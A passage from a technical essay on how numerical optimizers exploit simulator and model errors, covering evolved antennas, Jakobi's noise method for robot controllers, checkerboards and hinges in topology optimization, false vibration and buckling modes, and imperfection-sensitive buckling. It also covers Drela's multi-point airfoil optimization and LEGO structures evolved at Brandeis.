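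The first antenna was weak near its axis because its score did not cover those angles. The simulator, NEC, had predicted its gain well enough in the directions the score did cover. The ST5 antenna's success also doesn't show that NEC is reliable for every shape a search might produce. The ST5 group limited the rewards, tested variations of each design and measured the finished antenna, so it is hard to say which precaution mattered most.

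### Scoring a real antenna

Linden later evolved antennas without a simulator. A genetic algorithm opened and closed switches that joined pieces of a real antenna, and scored each arrangement by the strength of the signal it received. This approach, called intrinsic evolution, automatically accounts for the effects of nearby metal, which are very hard for a person to predict. Lohn and colleagues use the term "in situ" for evolution that takes surrounding structures into account, and describe the effects of those structures as easy to include in an evolutionary search.

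Measuring signal strength has hazards similar to those of Layzell's oscillators. In a room, the antenna receives a direct wave and others that have bounced off walls and furniture. If a single reflected wave has half the amplitude of the direct one, the total can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the direct wave, depending on their relative phase. This 9.5 dB range is far larger than most improvements in the antenna itself. An arrangement that exploits a reflection is a real improvement if the antenna will stay in that spot, but it may be useless in another room or after someone moves the furniture.

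The feed cable can also be a hidden part of the antenna, because its outer surface carries current and picks up waves. If a receiver measures total power, interference from other equipment may inflate the antenna's measured performance. An open switch still passes a little high-frequency current, so a permanent copy with gaps in place of the open switches might behave differently. Engineers can test for these effects by moving the cable, turning the transmitter off and building the copy.

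Measuring signal strength from one transmitter also tests much less than the ST5 formula, which used the gain in 792 directions. Measuring all 792 for every candidate would require turning the antenna or moving the transmitter thousands of times, which is a strong practical reason to keep using simulators.

### Adding noise where the simulator is unreliable

Nick Jakobi, a robotics researcher at Sussex, found a way to evolve designs in a simulator without letting them rely on its errors. The method began with experiments on the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the robot's infrared and light sensors in detail, using values measured on the real robot. They evolved controllers with no random noise in the simulation, with about as much as the real robot had, and with twice as much. Simulated and real behavior matched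 most closely when the noise was about the same as the real robot's. Controllers evolved without noise could depend on a precision that real sensors lack, while those evolved with too much could come to depend on the noise itself.

Jakobi then proposed using noise more selectively. The experimenter decides which features of the world the behavior needs and models those reasonably well, with some variation so that the controller tolerates small errors. Everything else is in the simulation only because the program needs some value for it. The experimenter varies these other features so much between trials that no controller can rely on them and still score well every time.

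A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose a design's simulated score is

simulated score = real score + s × e

where e is an error in the simulator and s measures how much this design benefits from it. If e is the same in every trial, the search can raise the score by increasing s. If the experimenter makes e positive in half the trials and negative in the other half, its contribution averages out to zero. If the program keeps the worst trial instead of the average, a large s lowers the score.

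In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi describes a test in which Sussex's gantry robot, which hung from an overhead frame, had to steer toward a triangle and ignore a square. Controllers that consistently did well in simulation were extremely robust on the real robot, even under very noisy conditions. Jakobi also evolved a walking controller for a legged robot with 16 motors, whose movements would have been extremely difficult to simulate accurately. With this controller, the real robot showed all the intended behavior, including avoiding obstacles and backing away from those it hit.

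The same idea could be used with SPICE by giving every connection a new stray capacitance in each test. It is harder to apply to NEC. The random changes in the ST5 search varied the antenna but not NEC's errors. They would have penalized a design that needed a joint at exactly the right angle. But in Cebik's example, shifting the second wire slightly would have made little difference, because NEC exaggerated the gain over a whole range of distances. An engineer who knows that close wires are unreliable can forbid them, or reject any antenna that fails the average gain test. Jakobi's method also requires the experimenter to decide in advance which parts of the simulation to trust, and it gives no protection against errors in a part they wrongly trusted.

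## Why does topology optimization produce structures that only the computer finds stiff?

NEC overstates the gain of certain wire shapes, but engineers can exclude most of them from a search with rules about spacing and segment length. The finite-element programs used for load-bearing structures have an error that is harder to exclude, because it occurs wherever solid and empty elements alternate, even in structures with ordinary shapes. An optimizer without safeguards will fill whole areas of a structure with that pattern.

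Topology optimization computes where to place a limited amount of material so that a structure performs best. The program determines the number of holes in the structure and how its members are shaped and connected. Most such programs use gradients to improve a design rather than evolving a population of designs.

### Distributing the material

An engineer marks out a region, fixes the supports and loads, and sets the amount of material. The program divides the region into elements and gives each a density ρ, which is 0 for empty and 1 for solid. In the standard problem it then looks for the densities that

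minimize c = f · u

subject to K(ρ) u = f and (sum of ρᵢvᵢ) ≤ V*

where f lists the loads, u the displacements they cause, K is the stiffness matrix of the whole structure, vᵢ is the volume of element i and V* is the volume allowed. The quantity c, called compliance, multiplies each load by the distance that its point of application moves, so a stiff structure has a low compliance.

If each of 600 elements must be either solid or empty, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible designs, too many to test one by one. There is also no gradient to follow, because an element can't become slightly more solid. Programs therefore let each element's density take any value between 0 and 1. If stiffness is proportional to density, the result usually has large gray areas, where the density is intermediate. Such a design describes a sheet of varying thickness, which is no use for a part that will be cut from a flat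 plate.

The usual cure is a rule called SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization):

stiffness of an element = ρᵖ × stiffness of solid material

With the common choice p = 3, a half-dense element uses half as much material as a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness. Intermediate densities therefore provide little stiffness for the material they use, and the densities tend to move toward 0 or 1. Du and Olhoff (2007), in *Topological design of freely vibrating continuum structures for maximum values*, point out that the penalty has no effect at densities of 0 or 1, so it does not change the calculated performance of a final design that contains only those densities. They normally raise p from 1 to 3 during a run, so that the program settles the rough layout before the penalty becomes severe.

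After each finite-element calculation, the program works out how a small change in each density would affect the compliance:

∂c/∂ρᵢ = −p × ρᵢᵖ⁻¹ × eᵢ

where eᵢ measures how strongly the element is deforming. Engineers call this gradient the sensitivity. The program moves material from elements where it helps little to elements where it helps more, then repeats the calculation.

### Why checkerboards look stiff

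Early users of topology optimization often got designs with checkerboard areas, in which solid squares touched only at their corners. In their survey *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, Sigmund and Petersson (1998) recall that people once thought these areas were some kind of optimal microstructure. In *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's was artificially high.

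A small calculation shows how much stiffness the program wrongly gives a checkerboard of solid and empty elements. The most common element is a square with a node at each corner. The program calculates displacements only at the nodes and uses simple interpolation for the interior. Suppose a large checkerboard of these elements is stretched evenly. Two solid squares meet diagonally at every node and pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so the node stays in its evenly stretched position. Every solid square therefore deforms as it would inside a solid sheet and stores the same energy, while the empty squares store none. Half of the squares are solid, so the calculated stiffness is exactly half that of the solid sheet.

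Real mixtures of solid and empty space can't do this. For a flat material that is equally stiff in all directions, the Hashin-Shtrikman bound limits Young's modulus, the usual measure of stiffness in stretching, to

ρ / (3 − 2ρ) × the modulus of the solid

which is a quarter at half density.

| Region with half its volume filled | Stiffness, as a fraction of solid |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, calculated with four-node elements | 0.5 |
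| Stiffest real mixture with no preferred direction | 0.25 |
| Uniform gray under SIMP with p = 3 | 0.125 |
| Real squares touching only at points | 0 |

Parallel strips of solid material can also reach a stiffness of 0.5 along their length, but they have almost none across their width. The checkerboard's calculated stiffness is 0.5 in every direction.

The last row is zero because elasticity theory predicts unlimited stretching where a finite force acts on a single point of a flat body. Four-node elements are too crude to represent that local stretching. The penalty on gray makes the problem worse. With p = 1, the uniform gray would also have a stiffness of 0.5, so the checkerboard would have no advantage. With p = 3, the program can quadruple the calculated stiffness of a half-dense area by rearranging its material into a checkerboard.

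In *Stability of finite element models for distributed-parameter optimization and topology design*, Jog and Haber (1994) explained the problem more generally. The program solves for two fields together, the densities and the displacements, and some ways of approximating them are unstable. Engineers already knew of a similar fault in simulations of slow fluid flow, where a poor choice of approximations for pressure and velocity produces patterns on the scale of the grid. Jog and Haber concluded that the cause was "numerical rather than physical" and proposed tests to identify the unstable elements.

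An engineer can expose this error, like other solver errors, by recalculating the stiffness of a finished checkerboard on a finer mesh. But rerunning the optimization on that mesh can produce a new checkerboard with smaller squares, again one element wide, whose calculated stiffness is just as wrong.

Newer methods can also overestimate stiffness inside a single element. Some programs divide every finite element into many small density cells to get sharper shapes without more computing. Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen (2018), in *QR-patterns*, found that these programs can scatter disconnected bits of material through an element, in patterns that resemble a QR code, and that the calculation "highly overestimated" their stiffness. The displacement formula covers the whole element, so it can't represent separate pieces moving freely apart.

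### Better elements

Eight-node elements have an extra node at the middle of each side, and nine-node elements add one more in the center. The extra nodes let the displacements vary more freely within each element. In a large mesh, they also raise the number of nodes per element from about one to about three or four, which makes each calculation considerably slower.

Adding nodes to the elements only partly solves the problem. In one example from Díaz and Sigmund, reported by Sigmund and Petersson, eight- or nine-node elements prevented checkerboards only if the exponent p was below 2.29. At that value, gray material of half density has about 0.20 of the solid's stiffness, which suggests that the calculation still gave the checkerboard about the same stiffness. At p = 3, the gray material's stiffness falls to 0.125 of the solid's, so the checkerboard is again calculated to be stiffer.

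In this example, keeping p below 2.29 would prevent checkerboards but make nearly solid gray stiffer than any real mixture. At a density of 0.9, the Hashin-Shtrikman bound on stiffness is 0.75, while SIMP gives 0.79 with p = 2.29 and 0.73 with p = 3.

Another approach is to change the shape of the elements. Any two hexagons that touch in a honeycomb share an edge, so they never meet only at a corner. *HoneyTop90* (2022) compares square and hexagonal elements on a standard beam at half volume, with p = 3 and no other safeguard. The square-element designs contained checkerboards on both 90 by 30 and 180 by 60 meshes, while the hexagonal ones had none on either.

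### Finer meshes and finer structures

Checkerboards are easy to confuse with another problem, called mesh dependence. Sigmund and Petersson show the same beam optimized with 600 elements and with 5,400. The finer mesh gave a different and much more detailed structure, when it should have given the same one with smoother edges.

The solver may be accurate here. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones, without changing the amount of material, generally makes a structure stiffer. Any design can be made slightly better by making it finer, so the original problem, which has no mesh, has no best solution. The mesh sets a minimum hole size, and a finer mesh allows smaller holes. If an engineer reanalyzed the designs with still smaller elements, the detailed beam should keep most of its advantage over the simple beam, while a checkerboard would lose its advantage.

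In a second, milder form of mesh dependence, the finer structure is no better than the coarse one. A load that pulls in a straight line can hang from one thick bar or from ten thin bars of the same total width with equal compliance, and the program may return either.

Mathematicians can ensure that the problem has a solution by either enlarging or restricting the set of allowed designs. The founders of the method enlarged it in 1988 by admitting composites with infinitely fine internal structure. This gives a legitimate optimum, but one with large perforated or gray areas that are hard to manufacture. Most engineers want plain solid and empty regions, so they restrict how rapidly the density may vary across the design. This also counters checkerboards, in which the density varies as rapidly as the mesh allows.

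### Limits on perimeter and gradient

One restriction puts a ceiling on the perimeter, the total length of all edges between solid and empty:

perimeter = sum over element boundaries of (length × jump in density)

In a sheet one meter square with elements one centimeter wide, a checkerboard has about 198 meters of internal edge, compared with one meter for a sheet divided into a solid half and an empty half. Even a loose limit on the total length of internal edge therefore rules out large checkerboards, and mathematicians have proved that the problem has a solution under such a limit.

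The perimeter ceiling is awkward to use, though. Sigmund and Petersson report that engineers have to find a suitable value by trial, that too low a value may leave no valid design, and that the program sometimes has difficulty converging. Because the ceiling applies to the total perimeter, it also permits a few very thin bars. The formula also overstates the length of diagonal edges by a factor of √2, because they are staircases on a square mesh. This introduces a small new loophole, since the program can reduce the measured perimeter by turning edges to run along the mesh.

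Limiting the local gradient, the rate at which density changes with distance, prevents the thin bars. If density can change by at most g per millimeter, going from empty to solid takes at least 1/g millimeters. Petersson and Sigmund proved that this limit also makes checkerboards arbitrarily weak as the mesh becomes finer. But it requires as many as two extra constraints per element, or 10,800 for the 5,400-element beam, which they considered too slow for practical work. Limiting the average gradient over the whole structure requires only one constraint, but in 1998 they knew of no numerical tests of this method.

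### Filters

Sigmund's filter, which needs no added constraints, changes the sensitivities before the program uses them. Each element's value becomes a weighted average over its neighborhood:

filtered sensitivity of element k = [sum of Hᵢ × ρᵢ × (∂c/∂ρᵢ)] / [ρₖ × (sum of Hᵢ)]

Hᵢ = r − (distance from k to i), or 0 if i is farther away than r

Applying it to the evenly stretched checkerboard shows why it works. In this example, p = 3 and the radius r is 1.5 element widths. The "empty" elements have a density of 0.001 because programs avoid exact zeros.

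| | Solid element | Empty element |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of adding material, unfiltered | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Benefit of adding material, filtered | 0.48 | 520 |

Without the filter, the program calculates practically no benefit from filling an empty square. The filter makes that benefit by far the largest of any square, so the program adds material there and the pattern breaks up.

A filter whose radius covers only an element's immediate neighbors removes checkerboards but not mesh dependence, because the radius shrinks with the mesh. A radius fixed in millimeters removes both and roughly sets the minimum width of a bar. Filtering requires little computing and is simple to program.

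The filter's theoretical weakness is that the filtered values are no longer the gradient of the compliance, so it isn't clear what the program is minimizing. Sigmund and Petersson call the filter "purely heuristic" and say that anyone who discretizes first and suppresses unwanted patterns afterward "simply produces pictures that people want to see". They still rank it and perimeter control as the two most promising methods, because in practice the filter gave designs that did not depend on the mesh.

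Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, gave filtering a firmer mathematical basis by averaging the densities themselves. The program adjusts one set of numbers, blurs them, and uses the blurred densities in the finite-element calculation. With the weights from the example above, a perfect checkerboard blurs into elements of density 0.48 and 0.52. Under SIMP these have about 0.11 and 0.14 of the solid's stiffness, so the pattern no longer has an advantage. Bourdin proved that this version of the problem has solutions and that finite-element results converge. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) points out that arguments of this type still don't guarantee that finer meshes can approach every one of the problem's many local optima.

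Blurring also leaves a gray border around every bar. Many current programs therefore add a third step, a projection that pushes densities above a threshold toward 1 and those below it toward 0. *Towards end-to-end optimization in multimaterial 3D printing* (2026) uses all three steps and also applies them to the mixing ratio of the printed materials, because a ratio that varies from element to element can develop similar instabilities.

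The underlying error is still present in current software. *STORX* (2026), an open-source MATLAB program, comes with an L-shaped bracket optimized with and without a density filter, and the unfiltered design is a checkerboard. A filter that is too narrow also fails to prevent the pattern. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a checkerboard appeared because the filter radius was too small for the elements. A language model spotted the pattern in an image of the design and had the radius increased. The problem was not visible in the numerical log.

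### Smoothing the picture

Some users blur the image of the finished design, which hides the checkerboard, but the calculated stiffness is still that of the checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the underlying problem, and they warn that many commercial programs smooth their output images automatically. A density filter applies the same kind of blur during the optimization, so the program recalculates the stiffness of each blurred design and can look for a better one.

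An image can hide a checkerboard pattern even when nobody smooths it. In free material optimization, the program sets a full set of stiffness values for each element instead of one density. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) notes that this leaves no single quantity to draw in shades of gray, so a checkerboard in the stiffness values may not show up in the plot.

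Checking the numbers is safer. *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* (2017) describes a test for the four elements around each node. For three densities in a row, it calculates

m(a, b, c) = |b − a| + |c − b| − |c − a|

which is zero if b lies between a and c. The test multiplies four such values, one for each route from an element to its diagonal opposite. A straight edge gives zero on at least one route, so the product is zero. Two solid elements that touch only at a corner give 2 on every route, so the product is 16.

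### Hinges at a single node

The same corner contact causes a different fault in compliant mechanisms, one-piece devices that move by bending instead of sliding or turning on pins. A common test case is the force inverter, in which pushing one side inward makes the opposite side move inward too, against the direction of the push. The program maximizes how far that opposite side moves.

Bending material takes energy that could have moved the output, so a linkage of stiff bars joined by frictionless pins would do better. The program can imitate a pin with four-node elements. Two solid elements that share only one node must move together at that point, but nothing resists a change in the angle between them, so the calculated joint turns freely while transmitting force through zero width.

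Making a neck of material ten times thinner without changing its length reduces its resistance to bending by a factor of a thousand, which improves the design's score. It also reduces the force the neck can carry before breaking by a factor of ten, but this doesn't affect the score because the basic problem sets no limit on stress. The extreme case is the one-node hinge, where two elements meet only at a corner and the solver's error there adds to the problem of the missing stress limit.

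In *A Comparative Study on Robust Topology Optimization of Design-Dependent Pressure-Actuated Compliant Mechanisms*, Sarkar and Kumar (2026) still describe such hinges as a very common problem. They optimized a pressure-driven inverter and a gripper using four-, eight- and nine-node elements, and required the designs to also work when manufacturing removes too much material. In one version of the inverter, the three element types gave output movements within 1.5 percent of each other. The gripper's movement was 160 units with four-node elements, 120 with eight-node and 117 with nine-node, and the layouts differed. Sarkar and Kumar treat 160 as the better result, but they calculated each gripper's movement with the same type of element used to design it. Recalculating all three with the same fine mesh would show whether the four-node gripper really moves farther.

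Optimization still favors concentrated bending when corner contacts are removed. *Gaussian Ensemble Topology (GET)* (2025) builds shapes from smooth functions instead of switching individual elements on and off, yet a slender hinge-like member still appeared in its mechanism. The paper describes this as characteristic of compliant mechanisms, which is fair because engineers deliberately use thin flexible necks. But whether this one would survive depends on the stress in it, which maximizing output movement does not take into account.

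*Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) penalizes the peaks in sensitivity that lead the optimizer to produce small hinges. In a mechanism, an element's sensitivity depends on two stress fields together, one produced by the input force and the other by an imaginary force at the output. In the standard inverter, both fields are strong in a small hinge, so the hinge dominates the performance of the whole device. Inverters designed with the penalty spread the transmission of force over a larger area.

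A program can also make a soft hinge out of gray elements, whose densities are between 0 and 1. *topAC99* (2026) presents a short MATLAB program that controls the boundary between solid and empty with an equation from physics instead of a filter. It checks for gray hinges by rounding every density in its inverter to 0 or 1 while keeping the volume the same. The output movement increased, so the design didn't depend on gray elements. This check would not expose a thin solid hinge. A second design, optimized with elements half as wide, is better evidence on that point, because its output movement was only about 6 percent smaller.

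### False vibrations in empty regions

Engineers often want to raise a structure's lowest natural frequency, so that engines or wind don't set it vibrating. The frequency depends on the ratio of stiffness to mass:

frequency ∝ √(stiffness / mass)

Du and Olhoff explain how SIMP distorts the ratio of stiffness to mass. As density ρ decreases, stiffness falls as ρ³ but mass normally falls only as ρ, so the ratio falls as ρ². An almost empty element is therefore very floppy for its weight. Regions with densities below about 0.1 can then vibrate at very low frequencies, even though they will be empty in the finished structure.

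A false mode of this kind makes the design look worse than it is, so it isn't a loophole. It misdirects the search because the program is set to maximize the lowest frequency it finds, which belongs to an empty region. The usual remedy is to make mass fall faster than stiffness at low densities. One of Du and Olhoff's versions sets mass equal to ρ when the density ρ is above 0.1, and to 100,000 × ρ⁶ below that. The table shows how the frequency scale of a uniform patch changes, relative to that of a solid one.

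| Density | Stiffness (ρ³) | Frequency with the ordinary mass rule | Frequency with the modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 100 |

The nearly empty patches now vibrate much faster than solid material, so they no longer affect the calculated lowest frequencies. Patches with densities near 0.1 still vibrate slowly, but such densities usually disappear as the design separates into solid and empty regions. Du and Olhoff tried three versions of the rule and found negligible differences in the final designs.

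Pedersen (2000), in *Maximization of eigenvalues using topology optimization*, needed a remedy for this problem when designing a probe for an atomic force microscope. Sun and Khandelwal (2025), in *A cluster mean approach for topology optimization of natural frequencies and bandgaps*, still list it as an issue with standard SIMP and use powers of 3 for stiffness and 6 for mass at low densities.

Compression can also cause false modes. *Dissipation Dilution-Driven Topology Optimization for Maximizing the Q Factor of Nanomechanical Resonators* (2024) concerns tiny vibrating devices under internal tension. In early runs, some empty regions came under compression and produced false modes, which sometimes replaced the real lowest mode. The program improved the worst-scoring of several slightly different versions of the design, so a false mode in one version could determine the next step. The runs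 still converged, but the false modes could steer them toward poor designs.

### False buckling, and buckling strength that isn't there

A slender bar under compression can suddenly bow sideways, or buckle. The standard estimate of the load at which this happens solves

(K + λK_σ) φ = 0

where K is the ordinary stiffness, K_σ represents the destabilizing effect of the stresses, φ is the shape of the buckling and λ is the factor by which the load would have to increase. In an almost empty element both terms are tiny. If the stress term is too large compared with the stiffness, the element buckles in the calculation at a load that the solid parts could easily carry.

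*Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) shows how false modes can arise in the analysis of a simple column. The column buckled normally when analyzed alone, but surrounding it with elements of negligible stiffness, as in topology optimization, added false modes. An artificial mass term suppressed these modes and barely changed the column's own results.

A simpler remedy gives stiffness and stress slightly different rules. Ferrari and Sigmund (2018), in *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints*, use

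stiffness = E₀ + ρᵖ(E₁ − E₀)

stress = ρᵖE₁

where E₁ is the stiffness of solid material and E₀ is a millionth of it. An empty element keeps a trace of stiffness but has no stress, so it can't buckle. They saw no false modes in their tests. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019), which uses the same kind of rule, reports that some higher modes occasionally became false during a run, although the lowest buckling load generally changed smoothly.

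Four-node elements cause the opposite error. Their sides stay straight, so they resist bending too strongly, and a bar made of a few of them seems harder to buckle than it is. Ferrari and Sigmund calculated the buckling load of a column ten times as long as it was wide and compared the result with the exact formula.

| Elements along and across the column | Error with four-node elements | Error with an improved four-node element |
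|---|---|---|
| 10 × 2 | +49.4 percent | −0.7 percent |
| 10 × 4 | +49.3 percent | −0.7 percent |
| 20 × 4 | +11.8 percent | −0.6 percent |
| 40 × 8 | +2.4 percent | −0.5 percent |
| 80 × 16 | +0.5 percent | −0.3 percent |

Doubling the number of elements across the column barely reduced the error, while doubling the number along it cut the error by three quarters. The improved element has additional internal bending shapes and needs no extra nodes.

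Optimized structures often consist of slender bars only a few elements wide, so this error can affect the design. The buckling load of a flat bar rises with the cube of its width. If a program overstated that load by 49 percent, it could make the bars about an eighth too narrow and still calculate that they met the required buckling strength.

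## What goes wrong when the solver is accurate but the model leaves something out?

On a fine enough mesh, the buckling equation in the last section gives nearly the exact answer for a straight column with a perfectly centered load, but nobody can manufacture such a column. The equation leaves out the bends and dents in a real column, so a finer mesh does not reveal how they change the answer.

### When two kinds of buckling coincide

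A thin-walled box column can buckle in two ways. The whole column can bow sideways, or its walls can ripple while the column stays straight. Suppose an engineer has a fixed amount of metal for a square box and can choose its width b. A wider box resists bowing better, but its walls have to be thinner:

load that causes bowing ∝ b²

load that causes rippling ∝ 1/b⁴

Making the box 10 percent wider raises the first load by 21 percent and lowers the second by 32 percent. A perfect column buckles at the lower load, so an optimizer adjusts the width until the two loads are equal.

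Real columns behave differently near this optimum. Van der Neut (1969) showed this in *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members*, using a simplified column made of two load-carrying plates held apart by webs. When the two buckling loads were nearly equal, slight waviness in the plates removed a significant part of the column's strength, and it could fail explosively.

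The two kinds of buckling make each other worse. A slight bow puts extra compression on the inside of the curve, so the wall there ripples early. The rippled wall is less stiff in compression, so the column bows more and compresses the wall further. Neither kind is very dangerous alone, since a rippled plate can usually carry more load and a bowing column can roughly hold the load it has.

Augusti's model, a standard example in buckling theory, shows the effect with only two springs. A rigid upright bar carries a weight on top and has a hinge at its base, where one spring resists tilting north or south and an identical one resists tilting east or west. Orlando, Gonçalves and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear dynamics and sensitivity to imperfections in Augusti's model*, give the equations for a bar that starts slightly tilted. If the bar can move in only one of these directions, starts at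 an angle φ and has reached an angle θ, then

load / critical load = (θ − φ) / sin θ

This keeps rising as the bar tilts, so the bar leans but does not collapse. If the bar starts out leaning diagonally and is free to move both ways, each spring takes an equal share a of the initial tilt, and

load / critical load = (θ − a) × √(cos 2θ) / (sin θ × cos θ)

For an initial tilt of 1 degree, this expression peaks at 0.93 when θ is about 14 degrees, so the bar collapses at 93 percent of the load the perfect model predicts.

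The general theory of such losses began with Warner Koiter's 1945 doctoral thesis at Delft. According to TU Delft's *Influence of imperfections on the buckling load*, nobody before Koiter had described what makes real buckling loads differ so much from calculated ones. J. M. T. Thompson (not the Thompson who evolved circuits) and Giles Hunt later developed a theory of coinciding buckling modes and applied it to optimized structures. One was a truss column, a long frame of thin bars that can buckle as a whole or bar by bar. Neither mode is sensitive to imperfections by itself, but the combination is. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, notes that the early calculations exaggerated the danger because they treated each bar as separate, when the long bars continue through the joints.

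### How much strength a small bend removes

Shen and Wadee (2017), in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling*, calculated the loss for a steel box column 4.5 meters long. Its cross-section was 60 by 120 millimeters and its walls were 1 millimeter thick. The load at which a perfect column bows is

π²EI / L² = π² × 210,000 × 252,000 / 4,500² = 25,790 newtons

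where E is the stiffness of steel in newtons per square millimeter, I is the resistance of the cross-section to bending, in millimeters to the fourth power, and L is the length in millimeters. The walls ripple at 24,610 newtons, so the two loads are within 5 percent of each other.

Shen and Wadee then gave the column a bow of 4.5 millimeters at the middle and ripples 0.6 millimeters high in the walls, the largest imperfections that the European standard for steel structures recommends as a tolerance.

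| Column | Greatest load (newtons) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 24,610 | None |
| Slightly bowed | About 18,500 | About 25 percent |
| Slightly bowed, with rippled walls | Below 17,200 | Over 30 percent |

More precise manufacturing helps less than one might expect. Shen and Wadee fitted a curve to their results for the combined imperfections:

fraction of strength lost = 0.348 × W^(1/3)

where W is 1 for imperfections at the tolerance limit. Because of the cube root, reducing both imperfections to a sixtieth of that limit still leaves a loss of about 9 percent. The bow would then be less than a tenth of a millimeter in 4.5 meters.

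These are calculations, although a separate finite-element model agreed with them to within 8 percent. Physical tests have also shown the two kinds of buckling interacting. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five ribbed aluminum panels until they collapsed. A program had designed the panels using linear buckling theory, which assumes a perfect structure. Every panel showed significant interaction between buckling modes when it failed.

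Byskov cautions that the optimum for a perfect column "may still be the best" even after imperfections have weakened it. In the square-box example, making the box 5 percent narrower would separate the two buckling loads but lower the load that causes bowing by 10 percent. Imperfections would weaken the narrower column too, so only a calculation that includes them can show which column is stronger. Shen and Wadee report that an earlier study by Maquoi and Massonnet made this comparison for square box columns of equal weight. The strength of the imperfect columns hardly changed near the point where the two loads coincide, so matching the loads exactly gained very little.

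An engineer who adds imperfections to the model still has to choose their shape, because a column that tolerates one shape may be weak against another. In earlier work on other compressed members, Wadee's group found that ripples concentrated near the middle can be worse than the regular ripples of the buckling mode.

Some shells have coinciding buckling modes without any optimization. Koiter showed that a cylinder of certain proportions, squeezed along its axis, can have infinitely many modes at the same load. Optimization can add to the problem. Byskov and John Hutchinson studied a family of cylinders stiffened by lengthwise ribs, changing the number of ribs but not the amount of material. Interaction between panel buckling and buckling of the whole shell made all the designs more sensitive to imperfections.

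### An airfoil with a bump for every test

A model can also leave out conditions in which the finished object must work. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve the wing section of Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. Drela had designed the original section by conventional methods. The goal for the new one was to minimize drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its area and airspeed. In flight, the coefficient would range from about 1.0 to 1.5.

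With no limits on its shape, the airfoil became too thin to build. Drela added constraints on its thickness, the angles at its front and back edges, and its tendency to pitch nose-down. The optimizer then reduced the calculated drag by adjusting 40 shape parameters. Drela reports a 13 percent reduction, although the two drag values in the paper give 16 percent.

The improvement came from a small bump. At the low speeds of such an aircraft, the smooth layer of air next to the wing separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and then reattaches, enclosing a pocket of nearly still air. Mixing during reattachment causes drag. The bump filled the pocket and met the layer just as it became turbulent, so the layer reattached with little mixing.

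The pocket of separated air moves away from the fixed bump when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed an even larger pocket. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent too early, which increased friction and soon led to a stall. Adding shape parameters made the bump more precise but narrowed the range of lift in which it helped, so the wing section performed worse in practice as its score improved.

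Drela then scored the section at more than one lift coefficient, using a weighted average of the drag values.

| Lift coefficients scored | Shape parameters needed to approach the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | One bump; drag falls only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | Two shallower bumps; drag is still too high away from the scored values |
| Six values from 0.8 to 1.6 | 90 | Six bumps; drag varies much less between the scored values |

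Drela writes that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six-bump design. Adding still more conditions would probably make the bumps merge into a smooth surface. Drela proposes that the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters, because each extra parameter lets the optimizer adjust finer details of the flow.

Adding conditions quickly increases the computation, because each one needs its own flow calculation at every step, and the number of steps was several times the number of parameters. If the numbers of conditions and steps both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, ten times as many parameters require about a hundred times as many flow calculations. An engineer can use fewer parameters or limit the curvature of the surface, but either choice may exclude a better shape.

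The same thing happened to a wing section for flight near the speed of sound, where shock waves cause much of the drag. Optimizing at Mach 0.74 (74 percent of the speed of sound) removed the shock and reduced the calculated drag by 37 percent, but increased drag considerably at lower speeds. A version optimized at four speeds looked like a real improvement over most of the speed range, despite a hollow on its underside and a very thin trailing edge.

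This second example also left out a structural requirement. Drela had first fixed the section's thickness at a single point, and the optimizer made the section thinner on either side, where the wing's main supporting structure has to fit. Drela replaced that rule with a limit on how much the structure would stretch and compress as the wing bent. Drela concludes that an engineer using optimization still works by trial and error, but revises the problem statement instead of the shape.

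Drela found all the drag penalties with the same flow program that had produced the bumps. The program could calculate drag at any lift coefficient, but the optimizer had used it only at selected ones. Running an existing solver over the whole operating envelope is much cheaper than building a wing, and it serves the same purpose as testing an evolved circuit at several temperatures.

### LEGO structures that stood

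A crude model can produce designs that work if it is conservative. In the late 1990s, Funes and Pollack evolved LEGO structures in a simulator at Brandeis University, then assembled them from real bricks. The simulator treated each connection between bricks as a joint that could resist a limited amount of twisting, and ignored how the plastic deformed. It rejected a design if it found no way to distribute the weight of the structure and its load without exceeding a joint's limit. This check could reject some structures that would have stood, but that is safer than approving ones that would collapse.

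The simulator also used a 20 percent safety margin, so a joint that can resist 100 units of twisting counted as resisting only 80. Optimization tends to use up whatever strength the model allows, so a finished design may have no other reserve. The margin then has to cover both the variation between real joints and everything the simulator ignores.

The program evolved a crane arm to lift half a kilogram. According to Brandeis University's *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects*, people designed the crane's rotating base and gave it to the program as a set of constraints. The program also evolved a table, which Funes (2001) describes. The table was scored in stages, each of which counted only after the previous one was complete. The structure grew upward, spread out to cover the required area, became strong enough to hold 50 grams anywhere on its surface, and finally lost unnecessary bricks.

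That last stage depended most on the model's accuracy. Each brick removed improved the score until the simulator predicted a failure, so the search moved toward tables that were only just strong enough. The finished table stood, which suggests that the margin was adequate for a small, static structure made of nearly identical parts. But a few successful structures are limited evidence of the model's accuracy, and a count of how many designs fell down would be more informative.

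### Scoring a thinner and a thicker version

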